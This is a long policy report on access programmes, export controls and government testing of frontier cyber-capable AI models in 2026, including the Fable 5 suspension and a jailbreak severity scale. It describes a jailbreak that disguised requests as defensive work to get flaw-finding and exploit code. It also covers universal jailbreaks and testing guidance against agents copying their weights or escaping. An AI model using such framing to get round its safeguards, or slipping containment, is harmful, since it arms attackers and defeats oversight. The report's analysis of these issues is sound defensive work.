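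Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out the duties it has accepted as the finder of a flaw. Anthropic aims to have a person review each report, to include a suggested patch where its tools produce one, and to agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch. If a maintainer does not answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, and it then publishes the flaw when the disclosure deadline expires. The policy covers only flaws that Anthropic finds, so it does not bind a Glasswing partner that finds one in someone else's library.

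For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to shorten its publication deadline from 90 days to 30 for high or critical flaws and 45 for others, or to publish as soon as a patch comes out. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. The argument for a shorter deadline is that other companies may soon be able to find the same flaws as Mythos, since Anthropic expected them to have similar models within 6 to 12 months of June. But a volunteer who can fix one flaw in 30 days may have no hope of fixing twenty, and publishing an unrepaired flaw shows attackers where to look.

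It is fair to ask an unpaid maintainer for a few small things: a private address for reports, an honest answer about whether she can fix the flaw, and a look at a patch someone else wrote. If she has given up on the project, she can say so, which lets users move to something else. Asking her to deliver a repair by a certain date is asking for work, and somebody should pay for it. Companies that earn money from products containing her code are the obvious candidates, especially those that received free access to Mythos. Glasswing's public terms do not require them to pay.

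Most of the help so far has come as Claude usage credits rather than cash. In August Anthropic announced a $35 million Defender Advantage Fund for open-source repair, provided in these credits, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Credits can produce a draft patch, but they do not pay the person who has to decide whether the patch is safe. The $4 million in cash could pay for that review, but it is a small sum for hundreds of projects.

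### OpenAI's programmes and Glasswing's successor

OpenAI took a more open approach by letting people and organisations apply to Trusted Access for Cyber, which is now part of Daybreak. In May, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the standard model refused to write an exploit for a published flaw, but approved defenders could get one to check that a repair worked. The model still would not run the exploit against a live system. Defenders needed GPT-5.5-Cyber to do that, and OpenAI offered it to a smaller group with stricter checks.

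OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that, in the company's own test of advanced requests, its main model completed 2.0 per cent with Daybreak's Blue tier of access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires the Red tier, completed 95.0 per cent. Individual users must log in with a physical security key, which a scammer cannot copy through a fake website.

On 6 October, Anthropic replaced its single level of access for security professionals with three tiers. It said existing Glasswing members would move to the highest, Specialized Access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the entry checks. Individuals must show photo identification and can join only the lowest tier. Companies that want to carry out simulated attacks must show evidence such as a recognised accreditation and attest that they run background checks on staff. For Specialized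 Access, Anthropic reviews each application with the US government and allows at most 25 users.

Once admitted, Anthropic's users face much the same limits as Daybreak users on what they may test and whom they may serve, although they can apply for separate approval to work for customers. Anthropic normally requires them to allow data retention so that it can look for misuse. OpenAI also monitors use, and approval for Daybreak does not exempt a customer from data retention. Neither company's programme page includes a requirement to report flaws the model finds to maintainers or anyone else.

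The relationship is most one-sided when access is withdrawn. Anthropic may narrow or end access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An individual who switches off the required account security loses access to Daybreak, and switching it back on does not restore access. They have to apply again, with no guarantee of success. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a refusal or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI once removed some individuals' Blue access because of a technical error in its verification process. It apologised but was not obliged to restore their access, and asked them to reapply under its current rules, again with no guarantee.

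### Who gets in, and who can check

Anthropic, a private company, decided which hospitals and banks would be first to find the flaws in their own software. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Anthropic says it could not release Mythos widely because no company had yet built output safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse, so somebody had to choose who got access. At the launch, it also suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to this kind of work. The October rules are an improvement because applicants can now read the criteria and reapply after seven days, but Anthropic still decides, alone or with the government, whether applicants meet them.

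The Next Web reported a related complaint, that large organisations see what Mythos can do before everybody else and that the new sharing rules let them choose who hears next. The complaint is weaker for widely used software, because if Microsoft repairs Windows, a village school benefits as soon as it installs the update. But that does not protect the school's own website, or the specialised program that a small hospital bought from a local supplier. The October change may preserve the large organisations' advantage. Anthropic says that running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for the top tier, yet existing Glasswing members move there anyway. A water company that applied in November would normally get the lowest tier.

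The Decoder pointed to Anthropic's commercial interest, because it publicises the threat from models like Mythos and also sells a product that protects against it. This is a reason to look for evidence from outside the company. Mozilla's repairs and the outside firms' reviews provide some, though Anthropic hired the firms. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found a spike in severe flaws published by 21 large software organisations. It thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains part of the rise, but it allows for other causes and treats the figure of 10,000 as Anthropic's claim.

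Anthropic has made its open-source findings easier to check. Before it reveals a flaw, it publishes a hash in a ledger. The hash is a string of characters computed from the details of the flaw. Once Anthropic releases those details, anyone can recompute the hash to check that they have not been altered. A match does not prove that the flaw was serious or that Anthropic found it first. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, examined the ledger and found several patches that seemed to predate Anthropic's report. In one such case, another company, AISLE, had found a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. VulnCheck also complained that Anthropic had not updated the ledger in its first three weeks.

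By November the ledger had 7,349 entries, all from Anthropic's own open-source scanning programme. No similar ledger lists the 10,000 flaws the partners found, so outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's total and whatever each partner chooses to publish.

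## The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic decided who could use its strongest model in Project Glasswing, but the US Commerce Department made that decision for 18 days in June 2026. The department acted as the supplier because it controlled permission to export, and Anthropic, as the recipient, had to accept obligations to regain that permission.

### From release to return

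On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which had fewer output safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went on general sale, with classifiers that blocked many cybersecurity requests and passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

By 11 June, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak for Fable 5 and told Anthropic about it. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call he happened to have with White House officials that day. The officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. On 12 June the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models.

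Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 that afternoon. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic would need a licence "until further notice" before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. US export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered foreigners in the US, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off that evening.

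The department had often used private letters of this kind, known as "is informed" letters, to restrict chip sales to particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed the underlying powers for publicly available AI systems.

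On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This order makes sense if the government was worried about unknown users, since it could check a short list of organisations but had to rely on output safeguards for the public. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day.

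### A serious flaw or a minor one

The defect was in Fable 5's output safeguards. Amazon's researchers worded some requests to look like ordinary defensive work, and the model identified several software flaws that it should have declined to look for. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Officials said Anthropic would not take the problem seriously. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote on X that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported the officials' most alarming claim, that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the stronger model's full hacking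 abilities. The National Security Agency also believed that users could remove the safeguards, according to Wired's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026).

A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call was only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, with no details, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic also says the government had explicitly approved the release. Both sides may be describing the same conversation, since a company that thinks a flaw is trivial will ask for the evidence, and an official with a 90-minute deadline may take that as a refusal.

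Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. It also reported that all eight models it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read Amazon's unpublished report at Anthropic's request. She said Anthropic was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had used open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted flaws. She argued that the model had only done what defenders need it to do, and that no fix could prevent this without making the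 model worse at defence.

Dozens of other specialists signed an open letter against the controls, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. But Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, so the letter is better evidence of what the profession thought of the order than of what the jailbreak could do.

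The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* makes the best case for the government. Anthropic had itself decided that the version without strict safeguards was too dangerous to release publicly. If people could easily get past Fable 5's safeguards, they would have much the same model as the one Anthropic withheld.

Anthropic's tests suggest that Amazon's results gave attackers nothing new, but most tools would do well on known and planted flaws. It would be more worrying if the same jailbreak also worked on harder code, where only a model as strong as Mythos can find the flaw. To find out, someone would have to try the jailbreak on flaws that the weaker models miss.

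Both sides also relied on CAISI, the government's testing centre. When members of Congress asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". The order is hard to explain if CAISI already thought this of the old safeguards on 12 June, but CAISI may have tested them later. CAISI's opinion has reached the public through Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety notes that, days before the order, officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations.

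More published evidence supports Anthropic's account of the flaw, although outsiders cannot repeat its tests without Amazon's report. Just Security noted in June that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. The only public evidence on whether Amodei refused a repair is a post by Sacks and accounts from unnamed people on each side.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, partly because Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to the government-approved list of Mythos users. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, openly doubted the administration's motives. If officials had other complaints, Anthropic could not have resolved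 them by repairing its safeguards, and the letter of 12 June did not specify what would resolve them.

### The repair and its price

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. That figure does not show how well the classifier handles other techniques. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

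The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests, especially in routine coding and debugging, because Anthropic sets its classifiers to block requests that could be either harmless or dangerous. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, so that a user who gets slightly past the limit still doesn't reach anything dangerous. Fable 5 already had a larger margin than any earlier Claude model, and security workers had joked about its refusals on launch day.

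Even a small increase in the margin can affect many people, because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose a model gets a million coding requests a day and 100 of them come from attackers. One classifier stops 90 of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the harmless ones, or about 10,000. A stricter one stops 99 and wrongly blocks 3 per cent, or about 30,000. The stricter classifier therefore stops nine more attacks a day but blocks about 20,000 more harmless requests. This could be a good trade if each attack might shut down a hospital, but a poor one if the attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

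Moussouris thinks it was a poor one. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she points out that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. Attackers can use foreign models or models with downloadable weights. She also expects other American developers to make their safeguards stricter so that the government does not single them out.

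Her argument is strong for this jailbreak, if Anthropic's tests are right, but each refusal does less harm than it sounds, because a programmer whose request goes to Opus 4.8 still gets an answer, often a good enough one. The loss to defenders depends on how many requests went to the weaker model, a figure Anthropic did not publish when it announced the repair. It promised to reduce wrongful blocks "over the coming weeks", as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported, but set no target.

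### Four commitments

Alongside the repair, Anthropic made four commitments to the US government, partly based on work it was already doing.

| Commitment | What someone could check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Early government access to major new models and their safeguards | Whether testers got both before release | How many days they get, and who decides which models count |
| Rapid notice of significant jailbreaks and misuse | Whether Anthropic joined the federal vulnerability clearinghouse and shared its threat reports before publication | What "rapid" and "significant" mean |
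| Staff and computing power for joint research | Whether Anthropic set up a dedicated team | How many people, how much computing power and for how long |
| Work on a common industry standard | Whether a standard appears | When, and whether anyone must follow it |

None of the four promises has a calendar date. Early access comes closest, because it has to happen before release, but Anthropic could keep that promise by giving testers two days with a model that needs two months of testing. The promise of rapid notice also sets no time limit. If Anthropic learned on Monday that criminals were using a jailbreak against water companies, it could tell the government on Friday and still call that rapid. A limit of 24 hours from the first credible report would remove the ambiguity.

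Anthropic promised a "significant" amount of computing power for research but gave no number, so the commitment is hard to measure. It can promise only to work on the common standard, because delivering it also depends on other developers.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June describes Anthropic's duties differently. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, lists three: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for releases, and to inform it of malicious activity. The list does not include computing power for research, so it is unclear whether Anthropic would risk its export permission by providing too little.

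The letter lets the department enforce the duties by bringing back the licence requirement if Anthropic fails to keep its commitments. This is a severe penalty for a late report, and the government might hesitate to use it for minor breaches. The department may also bring the requirement back "should circumstances change", even if Anthropic has kept all its commitments.

In return, the government lifted the controls. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that officials had told Anthropic they would do so once it had addressed their security concerns. The government promised little about the future. Spencer Fane found no criteria in the letter for reimposing the controls, and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. After 30 June, the arrangement was closer to a condition than to a reciprocal obligation, because the government can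 stop Anthropic's exports if the company breaks its word, but the letter gives Anthropic no claim if the government acts without good reason.

It also gave nothing to Anthropic's customers, who had lost both models without warning. Spencer Fane advises them to negotiate protections such as prompt notice of any government order, lower fees during a suspension, help moving to another model and, eventually, a right to end the contract.

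In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but asked for a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. In July, Kessler told Congress that he expected more rules on frontier models, but he did not offer such a process. He also said that developers who ignored the voluntary testing scheme in the president's June executive order now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

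### Scoring a jailbreak

Part of the trouble in June was that developers and officials had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which it had been working on with Glasswing partners. It scores each jailbreak on four points:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
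- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The sum of the scores gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. Assessors may raise the final level, for example if no quick fix exists, but they may not lower it.

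By November the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic helped to found, had released version 1.0 of a very similar scale. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* explains that the scale scores each of the four points from 0 to 3. Two invented findings illustrate the scoring, with the scores added up as in Anthropic's draft.

Suppose a student uses a trick to get a model to list the flaws in an old program for running web shops. The trick works on the first try and is widely shared online, so it would score 3 for ease and 3 for discoverability. But free scanning tools find the same flaws, so the capability gain and the overall rating are both 0.

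Suppose a researcher gets a model to write working attacks on hospital record systems. No other available tool can do this, so the capability gain is 3. The technique works on several record systems but nothing else, so breadth is perhaps 1. An attacker who knew it would need a few tries, which makes ease 2. The researcher took months to find it and has told only the developer, so discoverability is 0. The total is 6 out of 12. If somebody posts the technique online, discoverability goes up to 3 and the total to 9, even though the model has not changed.

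An agreement could set a repair deadline for each range of scores, such as 30 days for a total of 1 to 4, seven days for 5 to 8, and, for 9 or more, 24 hours to put at least a temporary block in place. The developer would have a week to fix the hospital jailbreak, or a day to block it if the technique leaked. It could fix the student's trick in an ordinary update.

Someone would have to score each jailbreak's severity, and the developer has a reason to keep the score low. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers. He says in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to his organisation but dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee to act. Anthropic has promised to start work immediately on the most severe jailbreaks, but only once it has confirmed how severe they are.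 A stricter agreement could count the developer's response time from when the report arrives and let an outside assessor settle any dispute about the score.

A repair deadline also needs a limit on wrongly refused requests. Otherwise a developer can always meet the deadline by blocking everything that looks similar to the harmful requests, including its customers' legitimate ones. The agreement could require the repair to stop a set share of attempts, including reworded ones, while blocking no more than a set number of extra harmless requests.

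On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would have a capability gain of about zero and would therefore get the lowest rating. This result suits Anthropic, but the reasoning is sound, if incomplete, because suspending one model does little good if attackers can switch to another. Officials could still argue for a higher rating under Anthropic's draft, since Moussouris said that nobody could properly fix the problem.

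A weakness of both scales is that the comparison changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A zero is reasonable for a well-known flaw. But if another company releases a strong model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of every comparable model will also score lower, even though attackers can do more harm than before. The Forum says that a jailbreak that scores zero is not necessarily harmless and that developers should handle it under their usual policies.

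### After July

The severity scale is the most visible result of Anthropic's promise to work on a common standard. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft co-founded the Forum with Anthropic, so the scale has a better chance of wide use than one written by Anthropic alone. The Forum invited comments on the unfinished scale until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on it before then.

The White House launched the federal vulnerability clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle, according to Moussouris. Anthropic had already promised to take part, so the government can now check whether it does. The public will find Anthropic's other promises harder to track, because the company did not promise to publish when government testers get a model, how many jailbreaks it reports to them or how much computing power it provides.

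Anthropic has kept releasing models in the same line. Its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, offers the latest model to individual subscribers and to developers, through Anthropic's own platform and the large cloud companies. The department does not seem to have reimposed the licence requirement, but it can still do so by letter.

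## Early access for government testers in the United States and Britain

Anthropic and other developers were already giving government testers access to unreleased models before June 2026, when Anthropic promised the US government wider early access. Like a Glasswing partner, a testing institute is a recipient of access. It sees a model before the public does, sometimes without output safeguards, and in return it should keep the model secure and tell the developer what it finds. It is also part of a government, which may have its own uses for the results.

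### What developers hand over

The first American agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024. They gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of the testing centre CAISI, access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They also covered joint safety assessments and research on reducing risks, as The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk.

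By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Staff from other agencies may join the tests and give feedback through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce.

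Testers have a good reason to want the safeguards off. If an ordinary model refuses to explain how to spread a pathogen, they learn only that the safeguards blocked that request, not how much dangerous information the model contains or what a criminal would get from it after a jailbreak. They can learn both by testing a version without safeguards, and then attack the ordinary version to see how well its safeguards hold.

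NIST's announcement mentions support for "voluntary product improvements" but no duty to act on a finding. A developer could apparently still release a new model days after learning that it could help an amateur make a toxin. This would be risky, though, because the government would know about the danger and has already used export controls to stop one model.

The public sees little of the results. In August Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its evaluations, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). By mid-October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and in November it still had no permanent head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

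Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its budget is about eight times the American centre's $10 million a year. It too gets models before release under voluntary agreements, but it publishes more of its findings. Its first public report on two years of testing came out in December 2025. Every system tested was still open to some form of bypass, according to the department's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

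NIST's announcement describes the American agreements in general terms, without quoting their clauses. Britain has published broad memoranda of understanding with several developers, and the AI Security Institute has publicized a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. These documents show what the parties hope to do together, but a member of Parliament who wanted to know how many days the testers get, or whether a developer may comment on a report before publication, would need the detailed terms.

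### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5, President Trump signed an order on early testing of models with advanced cyber capabilities. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register, directs agencies to develop classified benchmarks for measuring those capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are "covered frontier models".

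A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. For example, if the developer plans to give the model to a group of banks on 31 March, it could give the government access as early as 1 March, but waiting until 28 March would also fit the order's wording. In return, the government is to protect the developer's secrets with rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and theft by insiders.

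An earlier draft set a 90-day review period. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, wrote that the shorter period would let developers comply without delaying releases, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). He also said the scheme was for models with a marked jump in cyber capability, so a routine update would not need a review.

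The order bars using this scheme to create a mandatory licence. It also gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government, so if an official leaked a developer's model, the developer would need another basis for a claim, such as a confidentiality agreement. The Congressional Research Service identified three possible gaps in the scheme: a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, and the review might be too short to find the dangers.

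In practice, a developer may not feel free to decline. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reported in July that the White House had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of a model. That request and the suspension of Fable 5 give a developer reason to volunteer.

According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, the administration finished the framework by 3 August and planned to discuss it with companies the next day, but an official gave no details of its contents. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the framework itself is unclassified but that the White House did not publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked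 which models it covered and whether it barred developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them and attackers could learn what officials fear most. There is less reason to hide the rules on who gets access and for how long. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, which already have secure buildings and do not depend on developers for money, while leaving the final decision to the government.

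### The vulnerability clearinghouse

The order also required a clearinghouse for software flaws by 2 July. The White House launched it on 14 July as Gold Eagle. An official told reporters that it would stop organisations from wasting effort on the same flaws, and that engineers from government and industry would decide which to fix first. The White House did not name the companies taking part.

In August the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, launched the software behind it, which takes in reports of flaws, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that qualify then go into CISA's existing system for coordinating disclosure, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. This could help with the overload that followed Mythos, when several companies might each report the same flaw to a volunteer, by saving her the time spent checking duplicates.

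Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Companies also choose whether to submit anything, and they must first consider liability and confidentiality, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Experts quoted in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle might help organisations decide what to patch first. A public count of repaired flaws, like the one Anthropic keeps for its open-source findings, would help settle whether the promises are overblown.

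### What the European Union can demand

The European Union can evaluate models without developers' consent. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the model complies with the law, if the developer's documents do not show this, or to investigate a serious risk across the Union. The Office can appoint independent experts and demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

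If an evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about such a risk, the Commission can also require the developer to reduce it, restrict the model's sale in Europe, or order a recall. An American or British tester who finds the same danger has to persuade the developer or another part of government to act.

The EU's legal power to inspect models is less useful for seeing a model early. The AI Act's duties apply mainly to models on the European market, and a developer can withhold a model from Europe while selling it elsewhere. Inspection also requires people who know what to look for, which a legal right doesn't guarantee. AISI has spent three years hiring and training such people.

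### How Britain lost early access and regained it

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners. American bodies had received access, but AISI had not tested the model. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had not given the model to anyone outside the United States. He also said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

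On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models abroad until US authorities had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Bloomberg reported that the administration had told the companies to wait until US authorities considered the models secure. That would let the US block the models from being shared abroad, not just test them first.

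A senior US official told Politico that the developers are American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's testing of Astra, unless US testers had finished before AISI began. President Trump had also said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

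A more practical reason to test at home first is security. An unreleased model without safeguards would be valuable to a spy, and each added test site is another place it could leak from. If American testers find that a model can break into a widely used system, their government may also want the system repaired before any foreign government, even a friendly one, learns of the weakness.

The case for British access rests on the same dangers. AISI told ITPro that the risks do not stop at borders and that no country can tackle them alone. Britain has no major developer, so without early access it would get new models only when everyone else did, including criminals. AISI is also better funded than its American counterpart. Under the request Politico described, AISI would have to wait for American tests, part of which fall to that much smaller centre, which has no permanent head. Limiting the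 wait to ten days, for example, would have let the Americans test first without making AISI wait indefinitely.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its decision. American developers could again give Britain early access without displeasing the administration, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Telegraph credited his lobbying, while Narayan credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives with King Charles III.

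The Indian Express pointed out in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that ministers never confirmed AISI had lost access to any model other than the one from Anthropic. They had little to gain by complaining publicly. Under a voluntary agreement, a developer can follow Washington's request without breaking any promise to Britain, and an angry complaint from a minister might have made another request more likely. Private lobbying worked within about three weeks, faster than a court case would have. But Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models had already been released by then, so AISI had missed its chance to find their faults before the public did.

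When asked whether the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Nothing he announced would oblige Washington to give notice or reasons if it changed its mind again. British testers have kept working on American models since. On 1 December AISI published tests of two versions of Astra with their safeguards disabled, and Help Net Security described the tests in *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

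### How much access a tester needs

A tester who can only send prompts may wrongly conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability because the prompts failed to bring it out. Charnock and colleagues, who proposed the three levels of access, therefore count background information and time as parts of access too. A tester who knows how the developer trained the model can choose better tests, and one who is allowed to retrain it can see what a determined attacker would get out of it.

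AISI's December tests show why the length of access matters. AISI built a simulated company network and asked each model to take control of its research systems, starting without a password. Both versions of Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The typical run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours, so a tester with a week could complete fewer than four one after another. Running them at the same time helps, but a surprising result usually calls for a second experiment, which may not fit in the week.

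Testers of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, also need a record of every step. The researcher Sayash Kapoor gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. The booking may be correct even if the agent made a serious mistake along the way, and a tester who sees only the final result will miss the mistake.

Deeper access increases what a thief could steal or a careless employee could leak. Bucknall and Trager suggested a special API that would let researchers study much of a model while its weights stay with the developer. Charnock and colleagues think technical controls and practices from other industries can deal with most of the added risk. For the most sensitive work, a tester could go to the developer's building and leave with notes the developer has checked. This protects the weights, but it also lets the developer see what the tester is looking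 for.

The model itself may also cause trouble during a test. On 16 October CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for testing powerful agents, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies advise testers to let an agent reach only approved addresses, use computers they can discard afterwards, and watch for any way the agent could copy its own weights. They also recommend planting decoys that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area, and checking every control before restarting it. They ask operators to tell them voluntarily if an agent escapes. A week earlier Trump's new AI task force said that developers "must" report security incidents, so it is unclear how voluntary this reporting is.

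### Does testing help both sides?

In September 2025, Anthropic reported that American and British government testers had found a universal (general-purpose) jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the company's classifiers missed them. Anthropic redesigned that part of its safeguards instead of blocking only that jailbreak, which improved its product and gave the governments a model that was harder to misuse. AISI's testers later needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak, compared with minutes for an earlier generation of models. Developers' own work may explain much of that improvement, but the testers at least gave them difficult attacks to defend against.

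The public can also benefit. After the December tests, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reconsider their risk assessments. AISI cautioned that the simulated network had no human defenders and that a mistake in its router had made the attack easier than intended.

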